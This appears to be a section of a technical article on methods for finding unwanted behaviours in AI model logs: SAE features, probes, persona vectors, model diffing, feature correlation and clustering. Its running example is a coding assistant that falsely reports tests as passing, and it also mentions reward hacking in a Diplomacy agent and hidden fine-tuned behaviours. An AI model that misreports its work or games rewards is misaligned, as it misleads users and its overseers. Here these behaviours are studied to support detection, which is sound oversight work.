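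They compared the SAE with six alternatives. Two used ordinary dense embeddings from OpenAI and Google, and a third used an Alibaba embedding model that takes an instruction along with the query. The fourth was a keyword search using key phrases suggested by a language model. In the last two, a language model wrote up to 20 short phrases that might occur in a matching text, and the system searched for each phrase by dense embedding and merged the rankings. The version of this method using OpenAI's embeddings was the strongest of the six alternatives.

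The main measure was average precision. To compute it, one goes down the ranking, and at each relevant text notes what share of the texts so far are relevant. The average of those shares, with zero for any relevant text that the ranking omits, is the score. If a set contains two relevant texts and a method ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the score is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. These are the averages over all queries, with each method's settings fixed at the values that worked best across the six sets:

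| Texts | Example phrases with OpenAI embeddings | SAE features | Both rankings merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

SAE features did clearly better on responses, reasoning traces and stories, about equally well on the Pile and the abstracts, and worse on prompts. Jiang and colleagues say the features generally outperformed or matched the baselines, which is fair except for the prompts. Merging the two rankings beat either one alone on five of the six sets. This result seems more useful to a team searching a log, since the two methods evidently find different texts and neither takes much compute.

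For responses stuck in a loop, the average precision was 0.532 when searching with SAE features and 0.129 with example phrases. For prompts that mix languages, the figures were 0.810 and 0.235. No particular phrase is typical of a loop or a change of language, so a language model can't write good examples to search for.

The failures are harder to predict, because a search can fail even when the top feature's label looks like a good match. For short, direct responses, the mismatch was visible in the label. The top feature was "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", which describes a request for brevity rather than a brief answer, and the score fell from 0.657 with phrases to 0.434 with features. For prompts asking for a story, the top feature was "The user is requesting creative generation or writing from the assistant", which looks like a good match, but the score still fell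 from 0.719 to 0.110.

A false test report probably falls between these cases, since people have typical ways of saying that tests passed, and example phrases should find many of them.

The advantage of SAE features can also shrink when a language model judge reorders the results. Jiang and colleagues had one reorder the top 50 results of each search. For chatbot responses, the share of relevant texts among the first ten rose from 76% to 88% with SAE features, and from 72% to 90% with example phrases. On reasoning traces and stories, features still did better. So if the team has a judge check the top results, as it probably should, the choice of search method may not matter much.

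A larger reader model doesn't reliably help either. Jiang and colleagues compared features from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and measured how well each feature's activity agreed with an LLM judge's reading of its label. When they wrote new labels for each set of texts, the larger model's features agreed better on chatbot responses, which resemble the text used to train both SAEs, but they found no significant difference on the Pile or biology abstracts.

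Each set was a thousandth the size of the ten-million-trace log in the running example, so the scores provide little evidence about a behaviour that occurs a few dozen times in such a log.

### Choosing features from examples

Suppose the label search has turned up 40 false test reports that a person has confirmed. The team can now let the examples choose the features. For each feature i, it computes

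dᵢ = (share of false reports with feature i active) − (share of comparison traces with feature i active)

and keeps the features with the largest values. Jiang and colleagues use the same difference to compare whole datasets. To turn it into a search, the team can score every trace in the log by

score(d) = Σ dᵢ bᵢ(d)

where bᵢ(d) is 1 if feature i is active in the trace and 0 if it isn't, and the sum covers only the features the team kept.

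The result depends heavily on the comparison traces. If the team compares its 40 cases with a random sample of the log, "software testing" might be active in 95% of the cases and 5% of the sample. Its dᵢ is then 0.90, and the search returns anything to do with testing. If the team compares them with honest test reports instead, the figures might be 95% and 96%, and the search would no longer use that feature. A feature for missing software packages might now rank first, active in 45% of the false reports and 10% of the honest ones. That would suggest the assistant makes up results when it can't get the tests to start. But a search based on this feature would mostly find false reports with that cause and miss the others.

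The search is also likely to pick some features by chance. Suppose 10,000 features are unrelated to false reports and each is active in 10% of traces. Each should be active in about four of 40 cases, but by chance around 15 of the 10,000 will be active in 11 or more, which looks like a large difference. Choosing features on half the examples and checking them on the other half guards against this, though 20 examples isn't many for either step.

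### Training a probe

A probe skips the features and learns directly from activations. The simplest sort gives every token a score, averages the scores and adds a constant:

f = (1/n) Σ w · x(t) + b

The vector w has one weight for each number in the activation x(t), and n is the number of tokens. The logistic function turns f into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and the probe flags the trace if p exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts w and b to give high probabilities to the real cases and low ones to the rest. It does this by minimising a loss, which for one example with label ℓ (1 for a real case, 0 otherwise) is −[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)].

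For the false test report, the choice of negative examples matters as much as it does with features. A probe trained to distinguish false reports from unrelated conversations can succeed by detecting talk of tests, whereas one trained on false and honest reports has to find some trace of the missing test run in the activations. Forty examples are also very few for training a vector of 8,192 weights, so the team would need to limit overfitting, for instance by penalising large weights, and test the probe on traces it hasn't seen.

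Because the formula is linear, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. A team that stored one average activation per trace could therefore apply a new linear probe to its whole history in minutes, without running the model again. Each average contains 8,192 numbers and takes 16 kilobytes, so a million traces need about 16 GB, hardly more than the pooled features.

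The weakness of averaging is that a long trace dilutes the scores of a few tokens. Suppose a probe gives each of the seven tokens in a false claim a score of 5, and every other token a score of −1. If the claim appears in a message of 20 tokens, the average is 1.1, and the probe flags the message if b is near zero. If the same claim appears in a trace of 50,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 an honest trace would get.

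### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The team trained mostly on short prompts, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of their chips, and training on such prompts cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on long prompts, which they made by placing a harmful request before, after or inside a large amount of code. They made harmless long prompts the same way, using ordinary coding requests from users with personal information removed. These averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

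| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Rolling windows, the selected design | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
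| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with learned weights for each token, but the signal still got lost among enough irrelevant tokens. A probe that uses the highest-scoring token has the opposite problem and tends to raise false alarms on long inputs, as max-pooled features do in long traces. The version in the table has 20 heads, or separate sets of weights, and adds up the highest score from each. It caught every long attack but also raised a false alarm on four in five harmless prompts.

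The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest average:

f = max over t of [Σ αⱼ vⱼ / Σ αⱼ], with j running over the ten tokens that end at t

Here vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ its learned weight. The real probe does this with ten heads. One odd token is less likely to trigger the probe, and irrelevant text elsewhere can't dilute the score of a short harmful request. A false test report is about as long as the window, so the design would suit detecting one. The window only limits how scores are combined, so the activations inside it can still reflect the rest of the trace, including the absence of a test command.

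Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of this probe outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their results table its error is 2.50%, higher than that of Flash and Pro used as judges. The error bars are wide, so the variant's performance is probably comparable to theirs, which is impressive for a detector that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

The overall error also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because a probe that watches live traffic mustn't bother ordinary users. With thresholds set on that basis, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. Flash missed 14% and 21%. A search of old logs doesn't inconvenience users or keep anyone waiting, so a team can use a much lower threshold and have a judge sort through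 the extra hits.

Kramár and colleagues similarly combine a probe with an LLM judge. The probe alone decides the clear cases, and the judge reads only prompts whose probe score falls between two thresholds. Passing 8% of prompts to the judge, Flash, gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. At about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, the combination still did slightly better than Flash, though again the error bars overlap. For ten million traces of 5,000 tokens each, passing 8% to the judge would reduce the tokens it reads from 50 billion to 4 billion.

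Google DeepMind says the work contributed to probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, and the probes examined only users' prompts. A search for false test reports would need probes on model outputs, which Kramár and colleagues leave for later work.

### Searching along a trait direction

Some behaviours are a matter of manner more than of any one statement. An assistant that flatters its users may do so in a hundred small ways, and a team may find it easier to produce examples of flattery than to collect them. It can then compute a trait direction. If m₊ is the average activation over responses that show the trait, and m₋ the average over responses that don't, the direction is v = m₊ − m₋. A response with average activation x̄ gets the score

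score = v · x̄ / ‖v‖

which measures how far the response lies along the direction. This amounts to a linear probe whose weights come from a subtraction instead of training.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated the production of examples. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both instructions. Subtracting its activations under the discouraging instructions from those under the encouraging ones gives its "persona vector" for the trait. The paper did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small open models.

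They also applied the vectors to real chatbot conversations from public datasets, scoring each response by how much further it lay along the trait's vector than the model's own answer to the same prompt. Models fine-tuned on high-scoring responses then showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on randomly chosen ones, and an LLM judge had not flagged some of the high-scoring responses. The ranking can therefore find responses that teach a model the trait, but the experiment did not test whether each response shows the trait, which is what a log search has to determine.

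For the false test report, the opposing instructions might be "report every step as done, whether or not you did it" and "report only what the tool output confirms". But a model following an instruction to misreport may be in a different state from one that misreports unprompted. The direction might also find deliberate false reports but miss mistaken ones. Like the averaging probe, it could easily miss a single false sentence in a long message.

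### Whether SAE features are any good for known concepts

Once a team has examples of the behaviour, it could train a classifier on raw activations or on SAE features. Researchers have argued over the choice since 2025, when SAEs did poorly in two large evaluations. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe both evaluations and argue that people have drawn too broad a conclusion from them.

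Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained two classifiers, one on the activation at the last token of the text in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and the other on the SAE features of that activation. They repeated the comparison with few examples, with very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, and with some wrong labels. The SAE classifier did not do better than the activation classifier in any of these settings.

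Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four methods, including a linear classifier on the activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected the concepts better than an SAE for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. SAEs were also less effective than a plain request in the prompt at making a model's output include a chosen concept.

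Google DeepMind's interpretability team then announced that it would deprioritise SAE research. Peng and colleagues present this as a reaction to the two evaluations, but the team also had negative results of its own. When it trained detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts, classifiers on SAE features generalised less well to unfamiliar kinds of prompt than ordinary linear probes did.

Peng and colleagues accept these results and explain that an SAE's reconstruction of an activation contains less information than the activation itself, so a classifier that sees only the features has less information to use. This argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for features when there are few examples, where a few well-chosen features might guide a classifier better than thousands of raw numbers. The experiments with few examples are more informative because they test the case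 where features were most likely to help.

Peng and colleagues' main point is that all of these tasks start with a concept somebody has already named. They think SAEs are most useful when the researcher is looking for the concept itself, as in "which concepts predict whether people click on a headline?" The answer may be a concept as familiar as surprise, but it counts as unknown because the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer in advance. A linear probe can't find such a concept, because it has to be trained on examples, and nobody can collect examples of a concept they haven't thought of. Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they mention some better recent results, especially where cost matters.

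The distinction is useful, but it doesn't quite fit log search. The queries in Jiang and colleagues' retrieval experiment were for known concepts, yet SAE features beat every alternative on some datasets. The alternatives didn't include a probe, because a probe needs labelled examples and the searcher had only a sentence. They also didn't include a judge reading every text, because the judge's answers were the standard for scoring the methods. So whether the team has examples, and whether it is practical for a judge to read every text, seem to matter at least as much as whether the team can name the concept.

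Some commercial evidence points the other way, though it comes from a vendor describing its own product. Goodfire says that Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, uses a detector built on SAE features to find personal data in messages to its AI products. Personal data is a known concept, so if Goodfire's account is right, a classifier on features can be good enough for production. This is compatible with the evaluations, which showed only that SAE features offered no gain in accuracy.

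A team may accept slightly lower accuracy because pooled features are all it has stored. It can train a classifier on them and apply it to the entire log with very little compute. A token-level probe requires running the model over the log again, which can take days, so pooled features are the practical choice when someone needs an answer the same day.

If the answer matters enough, the team with 40 confirmed false reports should probably also train a probe, using honest reports as the negative examples, and have a judge read the uncertain cases. If all 40 came from a search for "software testing" and "finished action", they include only false reports on which those features are active, and a probe trained on them may miss the same cases that the label search missed. Adding even a few dozen cases from user complaints, a keyword search and logs in other languages would help.

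## Finding behaviours nobody thought to look for

Before anyone complains about false test reports, a team has no description or examples to search with, but it can still look for anomalies. An anomaly is a pattern that is more common in one set of traces than in a baseline, a second set the team treats as normal. The baseline might come from an earlier model version, another product or last week's traffic.

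### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline largely decides what the team finds. Suppose four patterns occur in these shares of traces (the figures are invented):

| Pattern | Coding assistant, this week | Coding assistant, last week | Coding assistant, previous model version | Chat product, this week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False test reports | 2% | 2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Replies in the wrong language | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
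| Talk of software | 95% | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Flattery | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

A comparison with last week finds only the wrong-language replies. The previous model version is a better baseline here because it also turns up the false reports. A comparison with the chat product finds the false reports too, but misses the wrong-language replies because both products produce them. It also picks up the unsurprising difference that people talk to a coding assistant about software. None of the three comparisons finds the flattery. Running several comparisons helps, but they will all miss a fault that has been present since the log began and occurs in every product.

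A weekly comparison can also miss slow changes. A behaviour that grows by 3% a week, for example from 2% of traces to 2.06%, doubles in about 24 weeks without ever standing out from the week before.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming tasks with no system prompt, with one saying it was being evaluated, and with one saying it was deployed in production. Compared with no prompt, the evaluation prompt made structured, step-by-step analysis 22.3 percentage points more common, and the deployment prompt raised a very similar pattern by 18.2 points. Much of the evaluation prompt's effect may therefore come from having any such prompt at all. Using no prompt as the baseline can make the effect look like a reaction to being tested, so anyone studying how the model behaves under test should probably use the deployment prompt instead.

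Researchers who compare two models usually give both the same prompts, but in a production log the mix of tasks can change between versions. If coding grows from 20% to 40% of a product's traces, and 5% of coding traces contain a false report under either version, false reports from coding rise from 1% to 2% of all traces even though the model is no worse. To avoid this problem, the team can compare coding traces with other coding traces of similar length, or replay a sample of old prompts through both versions. Replaying is easy for single chat replies but much harder for agents, because the files and websites they used may have changed since.

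### Diffing two sets of traces

The simplest method is diffing. For each feature, the team computes the difference in its frequency between the traces under study and the baseline. The team uses the same calculation, on different data, to choose features from examples.

When Jiang and colleagues compare against several baselines, they subtract the highest baseline frequency, so a feature scores well only if it is more common in the target set than in every baseline.

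This gives a ranked list of features, many of which overlap or have poor labels. Jiang and colleagues keep up to 200 features with a difference above 3 percentage points and relabel them. A language model then condenses the list into at most ten hypotheses, such as "this response uses tables". An LLM judge checks every response for each hypothesised property, and Jiang and colleagues report the difference between the judge's counts.

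They tried this on ten models from 2025, using responses to the same 1,000 chat prompts and comparing each of three models with the other nine. Grok-4 stood out for offering further help, often in its closing line. The judge found this 46.3 percentage points more often in Grok-4's responses than in those of GPT-5, the next highest model. Grok-4 also asked for more context 45.6 points more often than GPT-5. In one riddle, eggs go in and out of a carton, and the question is how many have left the *basket*. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had never mentioned a basket, answered for several possible readings and invited the user to clarify.

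Garbled characters appeared 35.4 percentage points more often in responses from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B than in those of the next model. That could be a quirk of the model, but it could just as well be a fault in how software decoded or stored its output. Many anomalies in production logs are presumably logging faults too.

Jiang and colleagues also ran two text-only alternatives. In both, a language model lists the differences between responses to the same prompt, and a further step either summarises or clusters the lists. The clustering version also found Grok-4's offers of further help, at 46.1 points above GPT-5, so finding them did not require an SAE. The SAE method found larger differences on average across all hypotheses. More of its hypotheses also passed the judge's check when the comparison involved many models, but the pass rates were similar with only two sets of responses.

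The clearest advantage was in the number of tokens that the models processed to generate the hypotheses:

| Comparison | SAE features | Text-only, summarised | Text-only, clustered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A model and its fine-tuned version | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without added prompts | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

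Token counts don't translate directly into prices because the methods used different models. In the first row, 2.4 million of the SAE method's tokens went through Llama 3.3 70B, the reader model, while the alternatives mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap in token use is widest in that row because only the alternatives have to read the responses again for each comparison. This matters a lot for a team that already has a concept index, since a new baseline then requires only relabelling and summarising. Those steps took 1.1 million tokens for all three comparisons in the first row, and that number needn't grow with the log, so the team can try dozens of baselines.

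The 3-point threshold suits differences in style, but it rules out much of what a safety team would want to find. If false test reports rise from 0.1% of traces to 1%, they become ten times as common, but the threshold excludes the feature because the difference is only 0.9 points. Ranking features by the ratio of the two frequencies would catch the rise, but it would need a minimum count, since among tens of thousands of features some will go from one trace to ten by chance.

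Jiang and colleagues checked the method against known answers in two tests. In one, they had a language model rewrite 500 chat responses in 13 tones. In the other, they compared descriptions of films in one genre with descriptions of films in other genres. They scored the top five features from 0 (unrelated to the true difference) to 1 (the same). The features averaged 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. GPT-5, given both sets of texts and asked for the main difference, scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres.

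*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post by the same team, lists some of the features behind such scores. The third-ranked feature for the "organised" tone was labelled "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". Qt is a software toolkit, but the feature presumably ranked high because the rewritten responses marked their questions with "Q:".

Diffing also works across a series of models or time periods. Jiang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and kept only the features whose frequency rose with every release. Explanations that acknowledge trade-offs became more common each time, and offers of personalised follow-up appeared from GPT-4.1 onwards. Applied to monthly slices of a log, the same filter could catch growth that is too slow to show up in a comparison with the previous week.

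### Features that occur together unexpectedly

Correlation needs only one set of traces, because its baseline is what would happen if the features were unrelated. Jiang and colleagues measure it with normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / [−ln P(i, j)]

P(i) is the share of traces in which feature i is active, and P(i, j) is the share in which both features are. The numerator compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Dividing by −ln P(i, j) scales the result so that NPMI is 1 if the features are only ever active together, 0 if they are independent, and negative if they occur together less often than independent features would.

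Suppose feature A is active in 12 of 1,000 traces, feature B in 15, and both in 10. If the features were unrelated, about 1,000 × 0.012 × 0.015 = 0.18 traces would contain both. The ratio of observed to expected traces is 10 / 0.18 = 55.6, and NPMI is ln(55.6) / −ln(0.01) = 4.02 / 4.61, or about 0.87.

Most pairs with high scores are uninteresting. "Dog" and "pet", for example, occur together because their meanings are related, so Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs whose labels have low similarity as dense embeddings. They also drop features with labels about syntax. The 65,536 features form about 2 billion pairs, and Jiang and colleagues warn in an earlier post that many surviving candidates result from a poor label or from a single token that activates both features. Very rare features are also a problem, because two features that each occur in only one trace have the maximum NPMI of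 1 if that trace is the same.

The researchers tested whether the method can find a small pattern by planting ten texts among 990 from the Pile, the public collection used in their retrieval tests. The planted texts combined Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules with slang, or conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. Features for each combination appeared among the high-scoring pairs. A language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found the planted correlations only sometimes, and shuffling the texts could change its answer.

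They repeated the test with 10,000 texts, which the language model had to read in ten batches of 1,000. The table shows in how many of the ten batches it noticed each planted correlation:

| Planted correlation | 20 planted texts | 50 planted texts | 100 planted texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
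| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The SAE method recovered the correlations even with only ten planted texts. This is impressive, but the test favours the method in two ways. With 20 planted texts, each batch contains only about two, which gives the language model little evidence of the correlation, while the SAE method counts across all 10,000 texts. The researchers also found the relevant pairs by searching the labels for keywords such as "Croatian" and "emoji". A team looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have those keywords and would have to read through the candidate pairs.

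A more realistic case involves Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B on a public set of prompts and responses. Jiang and colleagues searched a sample of 10,000 pairs for features in the prompts that correlated with features in the responses. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses. They read the texts and found that answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this one.

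The phrase began as a formatting instruction to the model that generated the training data. Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to find out what Tulu-3 had learned from it. Tulu-3 used the phrase more often when a problem had several parts and a named character, even for some coding tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it.

That was a training set, but pairing features across authors should also work on production logs. A team could correlate features in tool outputs with features in the assistant's next message. If a "connection timed out" feature in the tool output often occurred with a "finished action" feature in the message, the team could read those traces and might discover the false test reports without any complaints.

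### Clustering on chosen features

Clustering groups similar traces together. With dense embeddings, the groups mostly follow topic, for the same reason that dense embedding searches do. With a concept index, the team can choose which features count towards similarity.

Jiang and colleagues record only whether each feature is active. They measure the similarity of two texts by the Jaccard index, which is the number of features the texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose each trace has 2,000 active features. A false test report about a payments website might share 1,200 of them with an honest report about the same website, for a similarity of 1,200 / 2,800 = 0.43, but only 300 with a false report about a video game, for a similarity of 300 / 3,700 = 0.08. Clustering on all the features would therefore group the traces by project.

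Suppose we keep only features whose labels concern claims, checks and failures, and each trace has 20 of them. If the two false reports share 15, their similarity is 15 / 25 = 0.6. If the false and honest reports about the website share 8, their similarity is 8 / 32 = 0.25, so the false reports are grouped together. Someone has to choose "claims, checks and failures" first, so the search still depends on some suspicion, though a much vaguer one than "the assistant lies about tests".

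For a test with known answers, Jiang and colleagues generated 960 news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style, and whether they dealt with the past, present or future. After filtering the features, they could cluster the paragraphs by each of these properties separately. Ordinary dense embeddings mostly grouped them by topic, and so did an embedding model that accepts instructions about what to group by.

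They also clustered 1,000 solutions to school maths problems, using the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". These groups reflected how the solutions were written, such as with "First" and "Then" or with connectives like "so" and "since". Dense embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or travel times. To measure how distinct the groups were, the researchers had a language model assign each text to a group using only the group descriptions. In the SAE examples shown, it correctly placed 55% to 75% of the texts in a group, against 42% to 98% for dense embeddings.

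The method and both kinds of embedding failed on public sets of tweets that people had sorted by sentiment or emotion. Jiang and colleagues explain that every feature counts equally, so if an SAE has learned many features for sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate varieties of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

Rare behaviours are a bigger problem when clustering a log. If ten million traces fall into 1,000 clusters and all 300 false reports land in one cluster of average size, they make up 3% of it. Jiang and colleagues describe a cluster from its five most central texts and five most distinctive features, so their description would almost certainly not mention the false reports. Clustering is therefore better for getting an overview of a log, or for dividing up a few hundred traces that another method has already flagged.

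### How many findings are chance

Searching for anything unusual means running thousands of tests at once. Suppose a team compares two sets of traces with no real difference between them, and tests each of the 61,521 labelled features at the 1% significance level, which means accepting a 1% chance of a false alarm on each. About 615 features should pass by chance. If 700 pass in a real comparison, perhaps 85 of them reflect a real difference, but the team can't tell which ones from the list alone. Testing every pair of features at the same level should produce about 19 million false alarms, because there are about 1.9 billion pairs.

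One remedy is a stricter threshold, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature would then need a p-value below 0.01 / 61,521, or about 0.00000016. That makes even one false alarm unlikely but will discard weaker real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first k features, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 61,521. If the 100th p-value is 0.00008, for example, the team can keep at least 100 features and expect about 5% of the list to be false alarms, which is usually good enough for a first look.

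Both corrections assume that the p-values are right, and in logs they often aren't. If one customer's automated job produces 20,000 nearly identical traces, a standard test will treat them as 20,000 independent pieces of evidence. Counting customers instead of traces is safer. Alternatively, the team can shuffle whole customers between the two sets many times and see how large a difference arises by chance.

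A simpler safeguard is to check the candidates on a held-back half of the traces, as with features chosen from examples. At the 1% level, about six of the 615 chance hits should pass this second test. The split should be random within the same period, since a fault that lasted two days would be missing from a test set drawn from the following week.

An LLM judge is no substitute for testing on new data if it reads the texts that suggested the hypothesis. It can catch a wrong label, but it can't rule out a pattern that arose by chance, because the pattern is present in those texts. Jiang and colleagues did test some of their findings on new data. From about 70 pairs of features whose correlation had strengthened over successive OpenAI models, they chose one linking role-play prompts to poetic descriptions of nature, "largely out of interest", and generated 185 new role-play prompts. The judge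 found that newer models were more likely to describe objects as if they were alive, and that GPT-5 did so almost every time.

In a large log, even a small change can be statistically significant. With a million independent traces on each side, a feature that goes from 3.00% to 3.15% passes even the Bonferroni threshold, but the cause may just be a school holiday. Someone has to read the traces to find out. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool that can rank features by how often a text classifier errs when they are active. Five PhD students tried it, and a common request was to see whole texts instead of the few words around each feature's peak. Without the whole texts, they couldn't always tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

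### Features in training logs

Of these studies, the Diplomacy work by Yan and colleagues is the closest to a log investigation. They had 6,400 traces from two training runs, one in which the agent improved and one in which it didn't, and mostly analysed 900 traces from the successful run. Using early training as the baseline, they identified features that became more or less common over training, and used these and groups of related features to form hypotheses about what had changed.

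The agent began catching its own errors mid-thought more often, playing Napoleon with royal titles, and switching into foreign languages during conversations. Yan and colleagues also report an unexpected case of reward hacking. Adding what they had learned to an untrained agent's instructions improved its score by 14.2%.

The test of these hypotheses was stricter than in most such studies. Given two 250-token samples, one from early in training and one from late, three language models predicted which was later, first without the hypothesis and then with it. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their accuracy.

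| Source of hypotheses | Passed |
| --- | --- |
| Groups of related features | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 |
| Summaries written by language models | 3 of 14 |

At the 5% significance level, 29 worthless hypotheses would produce one or two passes by chance, so luck doesn't explain the result for grouped features. The comparison with summaries is less convincing. A hypothesis drawn from a summary might be that the agent proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players, but a 250-token sample from a 50,000-token game will rarely contain both the pact and the plan. Short samples favour the brief, local patterns that token-level features detect.

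The methods did worse when tested with people. Three experts in language models that play Diplomacy rated the summaries and the grouped features highly, and some called the summaries very helpful. But when people tried to use the hypotheses for a task, Yan and colleagues found that most of those from summaries didn't help. Only a subset of the SAE hypotheses proved useful, and even interesting-looking SAE features could be "worse than useless". An investigator's sense that a finding is illuminating is therefore weak evidence that it will be useful.

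The study is also partly a product demonstration. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026), a post about the same work, presents it as an application of a tool named Baskerville to the training runs of Good Start Labs, and two of the paper's authors work at that company. The unflattering results of the user studies make the rest of the account easier to trust.

### Methods that only read the text

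A team can look for unsuspected behaviour without using activations, as Anthropic's Clio does for conversations with Claude. In *Clio* (2024), a language model extracts chosen attributes, or facets, from each conversation, such as its topic or language. Clio then uses dense embeddings of one facet to cluster the conversations, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, adds that the model summarising a cluster also receives facets from other clusters for contrast. Another model then grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

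The choice of facet limits what Clio can find. If it groups traces by the user's request, those with false test reports and those with accurate ones both end up under something like "fixing code". A facet for whether the assistant's claims match the tool record would separate them, but somebody would have to think of it and pay for a model to read every trace again. An SAE records thousands of concepts in one pass, though it can also only find what it has features for.

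LLM-driven feature discovery, a method from 2026, depends less on a chosen facet. A language model lists 10 to 20 notable features of each piece of a transcript, treating the user's turns, the model's reasoning and its responses separately. The method then clusters dense embeddings of these descriptions, and a language model names each cluster. The features tend to be broader and easier to understand than an SAE's, but extracting them costs more. Because the language model processes one piece at a time, it can't detect a contradiction between a final message and a tool record in another piece.

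Transluce released Docent in March 2025. Jiang and colleagues cite it as a tool for finding unexpected model behaviour but didn't include it in their experiments. They say such tools tend to rely on language models alone and to suit particular tasks.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) made the fairest comparison so far in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They adapted Jiang and colleagues' SAE method and a text-only method that lists, clusters and summarises differences. Each method analysed two models' responses to the same 1,000 real user prompts and produced hypotheses about how the models differed. An LLM judge then tested the hypotheses on responses to 500 new prompts. For each hypothesis, the judge recorded how often the behaviour appeared in either response (frequency) and, when it did, how often the hypothesis named the right model (accuracy).

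Accuracy and frequency are worth keeping separate. One of the models had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. A safety team would care far more about those 17 responses than about a behaviour that appeared for all 500 prompts, with the right model named 51.7% of the time, though both would give the same overall difference of 3.4 points.

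The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, and a panel of language models rated their hypotheses about equally interesting. The text-only hypotheses were more general and usually held up better on the data that had suggested them. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer one used more tables. The text-only method described tables that organise information, and the SAE method described more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up tables in plain text. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. With the risky-advice model, only the text-only method detected that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

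This doesn't necessarily conflict with Jiang and colleagues' results. They also found little difference in reliability when comparing only two sets of responses. The SAE's advantage appeared mainly when they compared many models, which Kempf and colleagues didn't test.

Neither method found the hidden behaviour of another model, which its developers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated this assumption in the responses, so no method that reads only the responses could have detected it. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. One way to use such access is to train a crosscoder, an SAE-like network that learns a shared set of features from the activations of two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that published uses have mostly compared a model with its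 own fine-tuned version, and extends the method to models with different architectures.

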